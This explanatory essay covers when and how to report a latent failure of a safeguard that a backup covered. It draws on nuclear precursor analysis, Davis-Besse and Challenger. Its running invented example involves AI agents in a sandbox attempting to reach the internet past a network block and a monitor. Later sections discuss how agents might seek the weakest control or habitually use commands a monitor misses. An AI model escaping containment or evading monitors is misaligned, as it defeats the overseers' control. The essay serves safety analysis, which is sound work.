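# Reporting latent safeguard weaknesses when a backup was in place

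## What is a latent safeguard weakness, and how does it differ from a near miss?

A latent safeguard weakness is a fault or gap in a protective measure that exists before anything reveals it. The idea comes from safety engineering. People who run reactors, aircraft and railways sometimes find that an alarm, valve or procedure would not have worked if needed, and must then decide whom to tell. Companies that develop artificial intelligence face the same decision about the controls around their own systems. The decision is awkward when nothing went wrong and a second control backed up the faulty one, because there is no damage to explain or accident to investigate.

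An invented example will help define the terms. A company develops AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own by writing and running programs, opening files and visiting websites. It tests each new agent on machines meant to be cut off from the internet, because an untested agent with internet access might attack someone else's servers. According to the company's safety report, two controls stand between the agent and the internet. A network block refuses every outgoing connection. A monitor, a separate program, scans the agent's commands and halts the test if it detects an attempt to get out. Some months later, an engineer moving the test machines notices that the rule behind the block names the wrong group of machines, so the block has never worked. No agent escaped, and when she checks the records she finds no sign that any agent tried to connect.

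The block and the monitor are both safeguards, meaning technical or organisational controls intended to prevent or limit a harm. A requirement that two people approve each test would also be a safeguard, and it too could be in place without working. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes organisations that keep human oversight in name while losing the capacity to scrutinise what a machine recommends. The latent weakness is both the wrong entry in the rule and the assumption, false from the first day, that the block worked. The monitor is the backup, meaning another safeguard that could have stopped the same harm, whether or not it ever had to. A demand is an occasion when a safeguard has to act, which here means an agent's attempt to open an outside connection. As far as the engineer's evidence shows, there was no demand.

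A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares reporting systems in nine American industries, uses "incident" for both near misses and harmful events, and "issue" for the conditions that come before them. An issue begins as a hazard, a condition of the system itself, and becomes a "situation" once the system meets an outside environment. The dead block was a hazard from the day someone wrote the rule, and roughly a situation from the first test that ran behind it. Without an event, there is no incident in this sense, and therefore no near miss. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and laws set their own thresholds, so their usage is one choice among several.

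The company's safety report also serves partly as a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear engineers have used safety cases since 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that a safety case should cover a system from the start of development until it goes out of service, and they criticise AI developers and researchers for concentrating on release. The engineer's discovery shows what an argument focused on release can leave out, since the fault lay in earlier testing. One premise of the company's argument is now false, and correcting the rule, which takes minutes, does not correct the report. The system may still be safe enough with the monitor alone, but nobody has yet argued that, and readers accepted the report's conclusion because it cited two controls.

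### Four situations

The same faulty block could have had four different histories.

| Situation | What happened in the invented case | Demand on the block? | Kind of occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demand ever exposed the weakness | No agent tried to reach the internet | No | Latent weakness, no event |
| A demand exposed it and the backup stopped the harm | An agent got past the block and the monitor halted the test | Yes | Near miss |
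| A demand exposed it and luck prevented the harm | An agent got past the block, the monitor missed it, and the server it tried to attack happened to be offline | Yes | Near miss |
| Harm occurred | An agent got out and damaged another company's server | Yes | Harmful event |

The rule was equally wrong in all four cases, so the outcome is very weak evidence about the state of the block. It is better evidence about the monitor, but only if an agent tried to escape. In that case the monitor passed a real test if it halted the agent and failed if it missed the agent, even if no damage followed. If no agent tried, the outcome is no evidence about the monitor, and the claim that it "would have" stopped the harm depends on whatever testing the company did beforehand.

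Where a real discovery belongs in the table also depends on the available records. If the monitor keeps the only log of connection attempts, an empty log could mean either that no agent tried to connect or that the monitor missed an attempt. The engineer can rule out a missed attempt only with a separate source, such as traffic records from the network equipment. Until she does, her finding that nothing exposed the weakness is provisional.

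Reporting rules usually start from events. Wei and Heim found that mandatory reporting generally applies to severe harm. For example, American hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, and airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the aviation regulator. Near-miss schemes cover much more, but they also require an event. The engineer's discovery would not trigger such a rule, because there was no event, no injured party, and no time from which to count a reporting deadline. If a single agent had made a single attempt, the company might have had a reportable near miss, even though the defect the engineer found would have been the same.

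Waiting for an event before requiring a report does have some advantages. An event has a date and usually leaves traces, and it helps distinguish a fault that mattered from the many that may never matter. Wei and Heim caution that a threshold set too low can overwhelm a reporting system with reports of doubtful use. They also note that some systems in nuclear power and civil aviation appear to accept issues as well as incidents. A rule can therefore cover a weakness that no event has exposed, but it must specify the condition, or its discovery, as the thing to report.

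### Defence in depth and latent conditions

In engineering, defence in depth means using several safeguards against the same harm. In a nuclear plant, these include equipment that cools the reactor, automatic systems that act at set temperatures and pressures, and heavily enclosed spaces. The layers back each other up so that no single fault is enough to cause a disaster.

The British psychologist James Reason took this idea from nuclear engineering and applied it to organisations. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) acknowledged that engineered defences had made many dangerous technologies largely proof against single failures. But he wrote that this "carries a penalty", because elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who control it. He had in mind operators whom automation had distanced from the process and left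 with little to do except watch. The opacity in the invented case is simpler, because test machines behave the same whether or not the block works, as long as every agent stays inside.

Reason distinguished two ways people contribute to accidents. Active failures are errors and violations with an immediate bad effect, and they generally come from people at the front line, such as pilots, train drivers and control-room staff. Latent failures are decisions or actions that may do no damage for a long time, until they combine with a local trigger to breach the defences. Designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff are most likely to produce them. For example, a technician who switched off the monitor halfway through a test would commit an active failure, whereas the colleague who wrote the wrong group of machines into the block's rule left a latent one.

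Ten years later, in *Human error*, Reason (2000) wrote of latent "conditions" instead. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of his models, attributes the change to advice from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer and long-standing collaborator. Wreathall argued that a decision can create a weakness without being an error in itself. For example, a company might write a correct rule for its block and later buy machines that the rule does not cover.

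Reason's term is wider than "latent safeguard weakness". It covers conditions that provoke mistakes, such as understaffing, fatigue and time pressure, as well as long-lasting holes in the defences, such as untrustworthy alarms and design faults. Only the holes are safeguard weaknesses, and they can do damage without a front-line mistake. After studying accident reports, including those on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, Reason added to his model a path that leads directly from management decisions to weakened barriers, with no unsafe act in between. The dead block is a similar case, because an agent could have got past it without anyone on the testing staff doing anything wrong.

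Reason cited an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, of 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. It identified 387 root causes, of which operators had initiated only about 8 per cent. Most originated in maintenance or in managers' decisions. These figures support his claim that most causes lie away from the front line. However, they come from reports of events, so they cover only latent failures that had already contributed to an event and cannot show how many others existed.

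Reason compared latent failures to "resident pathogens", the agents of disease that a body carries before it falls ill. He admitted that the comparison would be of little value if investigators could recognise such failures only after an accident. In his 2000 article he stated flatly that latent conditions "can be identified and remedied before an adverse event occurs", but he did not test the claim there. It is easy to believe for a simple fault, since an engineer can read a rule and notice the wrong machines in it before any harm occurs. It is harder to be confident that people can find a weakness in advance when it arises from the way several teams work together.

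He was less hopeful about the information that reaches managers. In the 1990 paper he described several feedback loops they could learn from. Most systems already had one for accidents and injuries, but the information it supplied was usually "too little and too late" to prevent anything. He observed that the loops that could reveal latent failures were rarely in place.

### The Swiss cheese picture and its critics

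Reason's best-known image represents each safeguard as a slice of Swiss cheese and each weakness as a hole. Harm gets through only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Reason writes that the holes are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location", and Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, describes them as opening and closing at random. This description fits a tired operator or a badly worn valve better than it fits the dead block, whose hole was there from the first day and would have stayed until somebody checked the block.

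The safety engineer Nancy Leveson raised a more serious objection in 2011, which Larouzee and Le Coze quote: in this model "independence of the barriers is assumed". If two safeguards fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail on the same occasion can be very small. But if the block and the monitor both take their list of machines from one file, a wrong line in that file disables both, even though a drawing of the company's defences would still show two slices. Engineers call the failure of two or more safeguards for one shared reason a common-cause failure.

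Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defends Reason's model. Much of his essay answers Leveson's larger charge that Reason had merely reinvented the domino theory of the 1930s, in which one event topples the next. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* also classes both as chain-of-event models. Hopkins replies that one falling domino is enough to knock down the next, whereas in Reason's model the failure of one barrier normally leaves the next one standing. Each failure is necessary for the accident, but none is sufficient. He writes that the probability of all the barriers failing together is exceedingly small if they are independent, but concedes in a footnote that often they are not fully independent, adding that "this is not the fault of the model".

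Reason defended the picture by saying it was "never intended to be a scientific model on that level". Larouzee and Le Coze add that critics target the simplified 2000 drawing and neglect his fuller versions.

Hopkins has the stronger argument about dominoes, but given his concession about independence, Leveson's point still holds on the question that matters here. A company that has just found one slice missing wants to know how far it can trust the other, and the drawing doesn't show that. People also interpret the drawing differently. When Perneger surveyed health professionals who used the model regularly, only about half correctly understood the arrow through the holes as a path towards an accident. Hopkins's more useful remark is that major accidents occur "because the barriers, that were supposed to be in place, were not". The engineer has found one such barrier, and she or someone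 else now has to check whether the monitor is another.

### Four acts that go by the name of reporting

She also has to decide whether and how to report the discovery. She can tell her colleagues, including those who run the tests, maintain the monitor or wrote the safety report, and they can stop the tests, repair the rule and look for the same mistake elsewhere. If she corrects the entry and tells nobody, the block will work from then on, but the company will learn nothing about its other safeguards.

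If a company tells a regulator, the regulator can check the repair independently and compare the case with what other companies have disclosed. It can also punish the company. Wei and Heim observe that learning from failures and holding companies to account often require opposite designs for a reporting system, because people will hesitate to volunteer information that may get them fined. American aviation partly separates the two by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run a confidential reporting system for the regulator.

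Other companies may use the same software and have the same weakness. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has long run a network through which its member utilities, inside and outside the United States, share information about significant events. AI developers compete in a fast-moving market, and Wei and Heim point out that these companies have been reluctant to share technical details of their models, let alone details of their mistakes.

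The public includes everyone who read the safety report and believed that two controls were in place. A correction would fix that belief, but a full description of an unfixed weakness could also help an attacker. For that reason, Wei and Heim distinguish safety, which protects outsiders from an AI system, from security, which protects the system from outsiders. They consider sharing information about safety hazards critical to learning, but say that sharing information about security vulnerabilities carries risks. A faulty network block may well be both a safety hazard and a security vulnerability, if a connection that lets an agent out can also let an intruder in.

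These audiences need different details at different times. The testing staff need the exact rule immediately, while a reader of the safety report may need only a short correction after the repair. Someone can therefore consistently believe that the company should record every such weakness in its own fault log and oppose publishing most of them.

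## How serious is a failed safeguard when a backup was in place?

Who a company should tell about a failed network block depends partly on how much danger the failure created. Because the failure caused no damage, the danger has to be measured another way. Nuclear engineers grade a weakness by how much protection remained while it lasted. In the hypothetical case, that means estimating how often agents try to reach the internet, how often the monitor misses those attempts, and how long the block was not working.

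### Two layers, then one

Suppose the company had worked from the following invented figures. Agents make 50 attempts a year to open an outside connection. A working block fails to stop 1 attempt in 100, and the monitor misses 1 in 20 of those that get past the block. If the two controls fail independently, the company should expect

50 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 0.025 escapes a year,

or one escape in 40 years. Without the block, the monitor faces all 50 attempts, and the expected number is 50 × 1/20 = 2.5 a year. The monitor is exactly as good as before, yet escapes are now a hundred times more frequent. Anyone who points out that a backup was in place is right, but a monitor that misses 1 attempt in 20 was adequate only because so few attempts reached it.

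The next quantity is the exposure time, which is how long the weakness existed while the hazard was present. Weeks when the test machines were idle do not count, since no agent was there to escape. If the company had been testing agents for three months, the expected number of escapes is a quarter of the yearly 2.5, or about 0.63. If attempts occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − e^(−0.63), or about 47 per cent. A monthly check of the block would have limited the exposure to one month and the chance to about 19 per cent.

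The engineer can also use these figures to check her evidence. At 50 attempts a year, she should expect about 12 in three months, and the chance of seeing none is about four in a million. She found none, so either the estimate of 50 was far too high or the log does not record every attempt. Even if the log is complete, three empty months are compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 attempts a year, at 95 per cent confidence, so they do not justify replacing the estimate with zero.

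### One fault in both layers

These figures are based on the assumption that the two controls are independent, but they may share a configuration file. Suppose the engineer estimates a 1 in 10 chance that the wrong entry also disabled the monitor for the whole three months.

In nine cases out of ten, the monitor worked and the expected number of escapes is still 0.63. In the tenth, nothing stopped the attempts, so all 12.5 expected attempts succeeded. The average is 0.9 × 0.63 + 0.1 × 12.5, or about 1.8 escapes. The chance of at least one escape is 0.9 × 47 per cent plus 0.1 × 100 per cent, or about 52 per cent.

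| State of the controls over three months (invented figures) | Expected escapes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| Block dead, monitor works | 0.63 | 47% |
| Block dead, 1-in-10 chance that the monitor was dead too | 1.8 | 52% |

The shared fault nearly triples the expected number of escapes but adds only about five percentage points to the chance of having any, because the extra escapes all happen in the unlucky case where the monitor is dead. In that case, the expected number rises from 0.63 to 12.5, while the chance of at least one can rise only from 47 to 100 per cent. The chance of at least one matters more if a single escape could be catastrophic, and the expected number matters more if each escape damages another server. A company that quoted only the 52 per cent chance of at least one escape would make the shared fault seem minor.

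Two controls that normally work can still fail together for a shared reason, such as a power cut or a botched update. If this happened on 1 attempt in 1,000, it alone would cause 0.05 escapes a year, twice the 0.025 caused by independent failures. A more accurate monitor would not prevent any of these escapes.

Unlike the other figures, the engineer's 1 in 10 reflects her uncertainty about something that has already happened, and she can resolve it by opening the file. The answer will then be either 0.63 or 12.5, so this is probably the first check she should make.

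### What a clean record proves

Companies often base estimates like the monitor's miss rate of 1 in 20 on experience, but they tend to have little experience with a backup because few problems normally get past the first safeguard.

Suppose that agents had tested the monitor four times before and it had caught them every time. A monitor that misses 53 per cent of attempts would still catch four in a row about one time in twenty, so this record gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 53 per cent on the miss rate. With the block gone, a miss rate that high would mean more than six escapes in three months. The upper bound is 100 per cent with no attempts and 95 per cent after a single catch, so one near miss that the monitor stopped is almost no evidence of how good the monitor is.

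The company would need 59 catches without a miss to support the claim of 1 in 20 at the same level of confidence, and 299 to support 1 in 100. Its staff can stage escape attempts instead of waiting for agents to make them, but the staged attempts have to differ as real ones would. Running the same escape script 59 times would show only that the monitor recognises that script.

### Precursor analysis

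The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, applies similar arithmetic to real faults. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A precursor is an event or condition that removes some of the protection against a serious accident, in this case core damage (damage to the nuclear fuel in the reactor). For each plant, the NRC has a computer model of the chains of failures that could lead to core damage, with a probability for each link.

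The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains two measures. If equipment was faulty but no event required its use, analysts calculate the increase in core damage probability, which is the probability over the period of the fault minus what it would have been with the equipment working. If an event did occur, such as an unexpected reactor shutdown or a loss of outside electricity, they calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that such an event and the failures that accompanied it would lead to core damage.

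For the dead block, the first measure is the rise in the chance of an escape from 0.6 to 47 per cent. The second measure would apply if an agent had got past the block and the monitor had stopped it. The conditional probability of escape would then be 1 in 20, even though the monitor had worked that time.

A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama shows how high the chance of core damage can be even when an event ends harmlessly. The fire disabled much of the plant's safety equipment, but workers improvised replacements and the core survived. The NRC later estimated a 39 per cent chance of core damage if another fire disabled as much equipment. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, adds that the improvised equipment was more likely to fail than the safety equipment because it had not been tested as thoroughly.

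The NRC counts a fault as a precursor if it increases the probability of core damage by at least one in a million (10⁻⁶). At 10⁻⁴ it becomes an "important" precursor and at 10⁻³ a "significant" one, which the commission reports to Congress. For events, the lowest threshold can be somewhat higher, so that routine shutdowns do not qualify. This grading lets a small staff concentrate on a few cases. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 165 event reports from plants that year. The first screening removed 141 and left 24 for analysts.

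In the programme, exposure time is the whole period in which the equipment could not do its job. The NRC warns analysts not to confuse it with the time between discovery and repair. The network block's exposure time is three months, even though it was repaired within a few minutes of discovery. When an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and the evidence shows that it could not have worked since it last passed, analysts count the full month. The network block had never passed a test, so its exposure time goes back to the first day.

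Analysts also search for faults that overlapped. If two pumps were each out of action for three months, and the periods overlapped by six weeks, analysts assess those six weeks with both pumps missing and the remaining time with one. The search is incomplete because plants do not usually file an event report when one of several parallel sets of equipment fails. Inspection reports and conversations with inspectors fill some of the gap.

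A fault can rank very high in this system even if no accident has begun. At the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina in 1991, damaged valves and drain lines would have diverted much of the emergency cooling water away from the reactor. The fault lasted for one refuelling cycle. The NRC put the increase in core damage probability at 6 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 170, well above the threshold for a significant precursor.

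### Davis-Besse

The most recent case on the NRC's July 2024 list of significant precursors has the same value. It concerns Davis-Besse, a plant at Oak Harbor, Ohio. According to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the plant shut down for refuelling on 16 February 2002 and inspected the nozzles in the reactor vessel's head, the lid of the steel vessel that holds the fuel, during the outage.

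Three of the nozzles leaked. During repairs, one nozzle came loose, and workers found a cavity in the lid around it. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had corroded the carbon steel (normally 165 millimetres thick, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International). Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the reactor's pressure over an area of about 16.5 square inches (106 square centimetres). The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, concluded that the nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

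The lining held, so the backups were not needed. If it had burst, emergency pumps would have had to replace the water lost from the reactor, first from a tank and then with spilled water collected in a sump in the building's floor. In September 2002 staff found that loose insulation and unsuitable paint could have clogged the screen over that sump. Both emergency cooling systems and the sprays that cool the building draw on the same sump once the tank runs low, so one blocked screen could have disabled them all. In October they found that debris in the water could also wreck the high-pressure pumps. The unsuitable paint and the pump fault dated from the plant's construction.

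The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) modelled a year in which all three faults were present, and also ran them separately.

| Faults modelled over one year | Increase in core damage probability (best estimate) |
|---|---|
| Risk of a cracked nozzle blowing out, nothing else | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Damaged head, including the cavity | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Sump alone | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| High-pressure pumps alone | 2 to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
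| All three faults together | 6 × 10⁻³ |

The separate figures for the head, the sump and the pumps add up to little more than 6 × 10⁻⁴. Together the faults come to ten times as much, because their probabilities multiply. The corroded head raised the estimated chance of a large break during the year from 5 in a million to about 3 in 100. The NRC estimated that after such a break the sump had a 20 per cent chance of failing and the operators had an 80 per cent chance of being unable to restore it. Multiplying 0.03 by 0.2 and 0.8 gives about 0.005, which is most of the total. A clogged sump is tolerable if large breaks almost never happen, and a weak head is less alarming if the emergency cooling works, but Davis-Besse had both faults at once.

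The NRC's standard model used a sump failure probability of 5 in 100,000, a value from a 1989 study. The new estimate for a large break was 4,000 times higher. Earlier analysts had found that changing the old figure by a factor of 100 made no difference to the plant's overall risk. They were right as long as the reactor vessel was sound, but the result gave them little reason to check whether the figure was accurate.

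Inspectors grade each deficiency separately, on a scale from green to red. They graded the head red (the highest grade), the sump yellow and the pumps white. Yellow normally means an increase of at least 10⁻⁵, ten times the best estimate for the sump. The NRC still accepted the yellow grade because the estimate was uncertain, and its analysis found that less favourable but plausible assumptions put the increase in the yellow range.

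As in the invented case, the risk rose with exposure time. For the cracked nozzles alone, the estimate was 6 × 10⁻⁶ for six weeks of operation and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for a year, roughly in proportion. The exposure might have been shorter if FirstEnergy had seen what the warning signs meant together. In 1999 workers had to clean deposits off the building's air coolers nine times, after several years when the coolers had needed no cleaning. Nuclear Engineering International quotes FirstEnergy's admission that such problems "were all recognised, but no collective significance was recognised".

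The figure of 6 × 10⁻³ is uncertain because the NRC had no measured rate at which corroded reactor lids burst. It asked experts how large the cavity might have been a year earlier and how fast it might have grown, then simulated many possible histories. The lining burst in some of these, even though the real one had held. The NRC could not calculate a proper margin of error, so it varied its assumptions. The plausible results ranged from about 2 × 10⁻³ to 3 × 10⁻², a fifteenfold difference. The grade of significant precursor is much more certain than the figure, because all of these results are above the threshold for it.

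The final analysis appeared in January 2005, nearly three years after the discovery. In February 2002, someone who knew only about the cracked nozzles could have done the arithmetic correctly and still arrived at about one hundredth of the final figure. An early grade covers only the faults found so far, and a company that has just discovered one has good reason to suspect others.

### Counting the layers that remain

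Grading an event on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) takes much less calculation. Experts brought together by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency created it in 1990 to help explain nuclear events to the public. It has seven levels, and each is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with Chernobyl at level 7.

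Most reported events harm nobody, so they would all score zero on a scale that considered only actual harm. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) says such a scale would be "of no real value" for comparing them, so INES also rates damage to defence in depth. At a running reactor, the rating depends on whether anything called on the safeguards, how likely that was, and how well the remaining safeguards could have responded. At other nuclear facilities, assessors consider the worst possible consequence and count the independent layers of protection that were left.

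The manual illustrates the method with a reactor that has four diesel generators in case it loses outside electricity.

| What happened | Rating |
|---|---|
| Outside power failed and all four generators started | 0 |
| One generator failed a test, with the other three and outside power available | 0 |
| All four generators were unavailable for a month, but outside power never failed | Probably 3, if nothing else could have protected the reactor |

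The first row is the only one with a real demand, yet it is rated zero, while the last row, in which no event occurred, is rated level 3, the highest rating a harmless occurrence can receive. The rating is capped there because there was only a chance of an accident. The cap is lower where even the failure of every safeguard could do only modest damage. India's nuclear regulator, AERB, describes level 1 as minor problems with "significant defence in depth remaining" and level 2 as significant failures of safety provisions without actual consequences.

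Assessors may add one level for what the manual calls additional factors, which include common-cause failure, inadequate procedures and problems of safety culture. The adjustment is crude. At Davis-Besse the interaction between faults made a tenfold difference, which happens to match one level of the scale, but in the invented case a monitor that was certainly dead would raise the expected number of escapes twentyfold.

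The scale has no level for an AI company's network block, but its reasoning applies fairly well. The block's failure is worse than the failure of one generator in four, because it left one safeguard instead of three, and because agents try to get out about once a week while a plant rarely loses its outside power. A shared configuration file would justify a higher grade. An engineer could conclude all this on the day of the discovery without knowing the monitor's miss rate to within a factor of ten, though she would still have to decide whether the monitor counts as a layer at all.

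### Safeguards against something that searches

The nuclear industry had decades of operating experience behind its models and still misjudged a sump by a factor of thousands. AI developers have much less to go on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that the use of reliability engineering and hazard analysis for the most capable AI systems remains "comparatively limited". A developer may also replace its agents every few months, and each new agent may try to escape more or less often than the last and be better or worse at it. By the time the monitor's record is long enough to be informative, it may be of little use because it covers older agents.

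A more basic difficulty is that an AI agent trying to reach the internet, unlike corrosion in a nozzle, may well look for the weakest control. Suppose the monitor misses 1 attempt in 20 because it never recognises one kind of command, which agents happen to use 1 time in 20. The miss rate then depends partly on the agents' habits. If agents learned to use that command half the time, the same monitor would miss 1 attempt in 2, and without the block the expected escapes would rise from 2.5 to 25 a year. The 59 staged attempts would offer little protection against underestimating the miss rate in this way, because they put an upper limit on it only for attempts like those the staff thought of.

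The two controls are also unlikely to fail independently. An agent that can defeat a working network block is probably better than average at hiding from a monitor. If so, the agent's ability is a common cause of failure in both controls, and the original figure of 0.025 escapes a year was too low even before the rule went wrong.

Both nuclear methods avoid this problem by excluding such cases. The precursor programme does not evaluate security-related reports, and the IAEA states that INES is not for rating security events or malicious acts. Neither document explains the exclusion, and secrecy may be as much a reason as mathematics. An AI developer that uses these methods for an agent that searches for gaps is therefore applying them to a case they were not designed to cover.

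One response is to grade without failure rates. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents deserve international attention, and tries them on ten incidents. One criterion is whether a near miss revealed a failure that could affect other systems. Another groups incidents that share a root cause, so that several small ones can count as a large one. In one incident, a platform for AI agents had left a database exposed. The harm was limited, at severity level 2 or 3, but could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the database, and the incident met the near-miss criterion. The criteria avoid false precision, but they too start from incidents, so the dead block would not qualify.

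The NRC's treatment of the Davis-Besse sump suggests another way to grade the block: assume the worse end of the plausible range until there is evidence for something better. The engineer would give the monitor no credit until someone had tested it against an agent that was trying to get past it. The invented weakness would then be graded at 12.5 expected escapes in three months, as though the company had had no safeguards. The drawback is that if few AI safeguards have passed such a test, nearly every discovery will look severe and the grades will stop distinguishing between them. A company can reduce this problem by testing its backups before it needs to rely on them.

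A less drastic option is to state both figures, 0.63 with full credit for the monitor and 12.5 with none. The second figure depends only on the number of attempts and the exposure time, while the first also depends on a miss rate that the company may never have checked. The gap between them shows how much of the reassurance comes from the backup.

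## Why do organisations discount a weakness that a backup covered?

NASA's managers kept trusting a backup rubber ring in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets for three years after NASA had stopped counting it as a backup in its own paperwork. They had test results suggesting that the ring might not work, so their error was in how they used the evidence.

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against the hot gas inside. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, based its design on the Titan rocket, which had one ring per joint, and added a second to seal the joint if the first failed. The second ring needed a longer joint, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that this extra length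 made the joint bend more easily under pressure. The bending widened the gap that the rings had to fill, and the second ring could then lose contact with the metal and fail to seal the joint.

Engineers knew this before the Shuttle first flew. In a 1977 test, the booster joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", and he drafted two more warnings over the next two years. In 1980 a review committee recommended bursting a booster case with one ring removed, which would have shown how well a single ring sealed the joint, but NASA replied that its existing tests were enough.

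### A backup for a sixth of a second

NASA graded each component by what its failure could do. As the Presidential Commission defines the grades, a Criticality 1 component could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew by failing alone, while a Criticality 1R component had a backup that would also have to fail. In November 1980 NASA graded the joint 1R. The same entry recorded that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the pressure passed about 40 per cent of its expected maximum. After further tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring no longer worked beyond that point, and on 17 December 1982 they changed the grade to 1.

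The Shuttle's rules required most systems to be "fail-safe", meaning that the mission could still end successfully after one failure. The joint no longer qualified, so it needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two other officials later told investigators that NASA had approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead. Weeks denied any connection and said the booster had seemed to be "one of the least worrisome things we had".

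The new grade had little effect on what managers believed. Glynn Lunney, who was involved in the waiver as head of the Shuttle programme at the Johnson Space Center, told the commission that he had still expected two working seals except when the dimensions of the parts combined unfavourably. Several managers at Marshall thought the same, but neither the waiver nor the list of critical items contained that exception. Some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still described the joint as 1R long after the change.

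The managers were partly right, because the second ring did offer some protection at first. In August 1985 Thiokol estimated that the ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, that its chances of sealing would fall between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and that they would be slight from then until 600 milliseconds. People who called the joint redundant were generalising from the first 170 milliseconds to the whole flight.

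### The record before Challenger

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. The table lists four of the times it did.

| Flight | What inspectors found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion of a primary ring in flight, 0.053 inches deep | Did not report it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion of primary rings in two joints | Accepted it, since they predicted at most 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage had sealed in the laboratory |
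| January 1985 | Soot beyond the primary ring in several joints, and the first heat damage to a secondary ring | Called it "acceptable", citing "limited exposure time and redundancy" |
| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, a primary ring that had never sealed, eroded by 0.171 inches, and a secondary ring eroded by 0.032 inches | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

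In 1985, the reason given for accepting O-ring erosion in the space shuttle's booster joints included redundancy, more than two years after NASA had removed redundancy from the joint's criticality rating. This is strong evidence that managers were still relying on the second O-ring.

In April, the primary ring lost nearly twice the predicted maximum, but the secondary ring held, so the result could be taken as a success for redundancy. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, said the prediction applied only to rings that sealed. He blamed a leak check whose pressure was too low to expose a bad ring. Later checks used a higher pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had been wrong for the nozzle joint, it "should be suspect" for the joints between segments too. The second ring was less dependable in those joints. Roger Boisjoly,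 an engineer at Thiokol, had warned his managers in July 1985 that the same failure in a joint between segments could cost lives.

Cold made the backup less reliable. In 1985, Thiokol engineers tested whether a ring would stay in contact with metal that moved away from it, as the metal in the joint did at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Both rings were made of the same rubber, so cold could make both fail. On the night before Challenger's last launch, managers looked for a link between temperature and damage but saw none, because they compared only the flights that had suffered damage. Had they included the undamaged flights, they would have seen that rings had heat damage on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below.

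Challenger took off on 28 January 1986 with the joints at about 31°F. A joint in the right booster failed, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission concluded that those who decided to launch did not know the recent history of the rings, and would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts. Mulloy's launch constraint had apparently never reached the senior levels of the programme, although NASA's rules required it to. Five days before the launch, Marshall staff had also marked the erosion problem as closed in the tracking system, which Mulloy called a mistake.

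### How deviance becomes normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the rules when they approved the shuttle launches, contrary to the usual account that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives under schedule pressure. Each time the O-rings showed unexpected damage, engineers and managers formally acknowledged the added risk, reviewed the evidence, agreed that the risk was acceptable, and went ahead with the next flight. Each decision became a precedent for the next. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to regard as normal something that departs from its own original standard.

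The commission's evidence fits much of Vaughan's account. The waivers were official, the erosion limits came from calculations and tests, and Mulloy agreed when a commissioner suggested that the criteria for flight had risen along with the damage. The commission was harsher on NASA than Vaughan, however, and concluded that as the joint's problems grew worse, NASA had played them down in briefings. Normalisation is also a better description of how the organisation made its decisions than of what everybody in it thought, because there was open alarm. In October 1985 a Thiokol manager, Robert Ebeling, began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" He told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, but admitted to the commission that he had not told "the right people".

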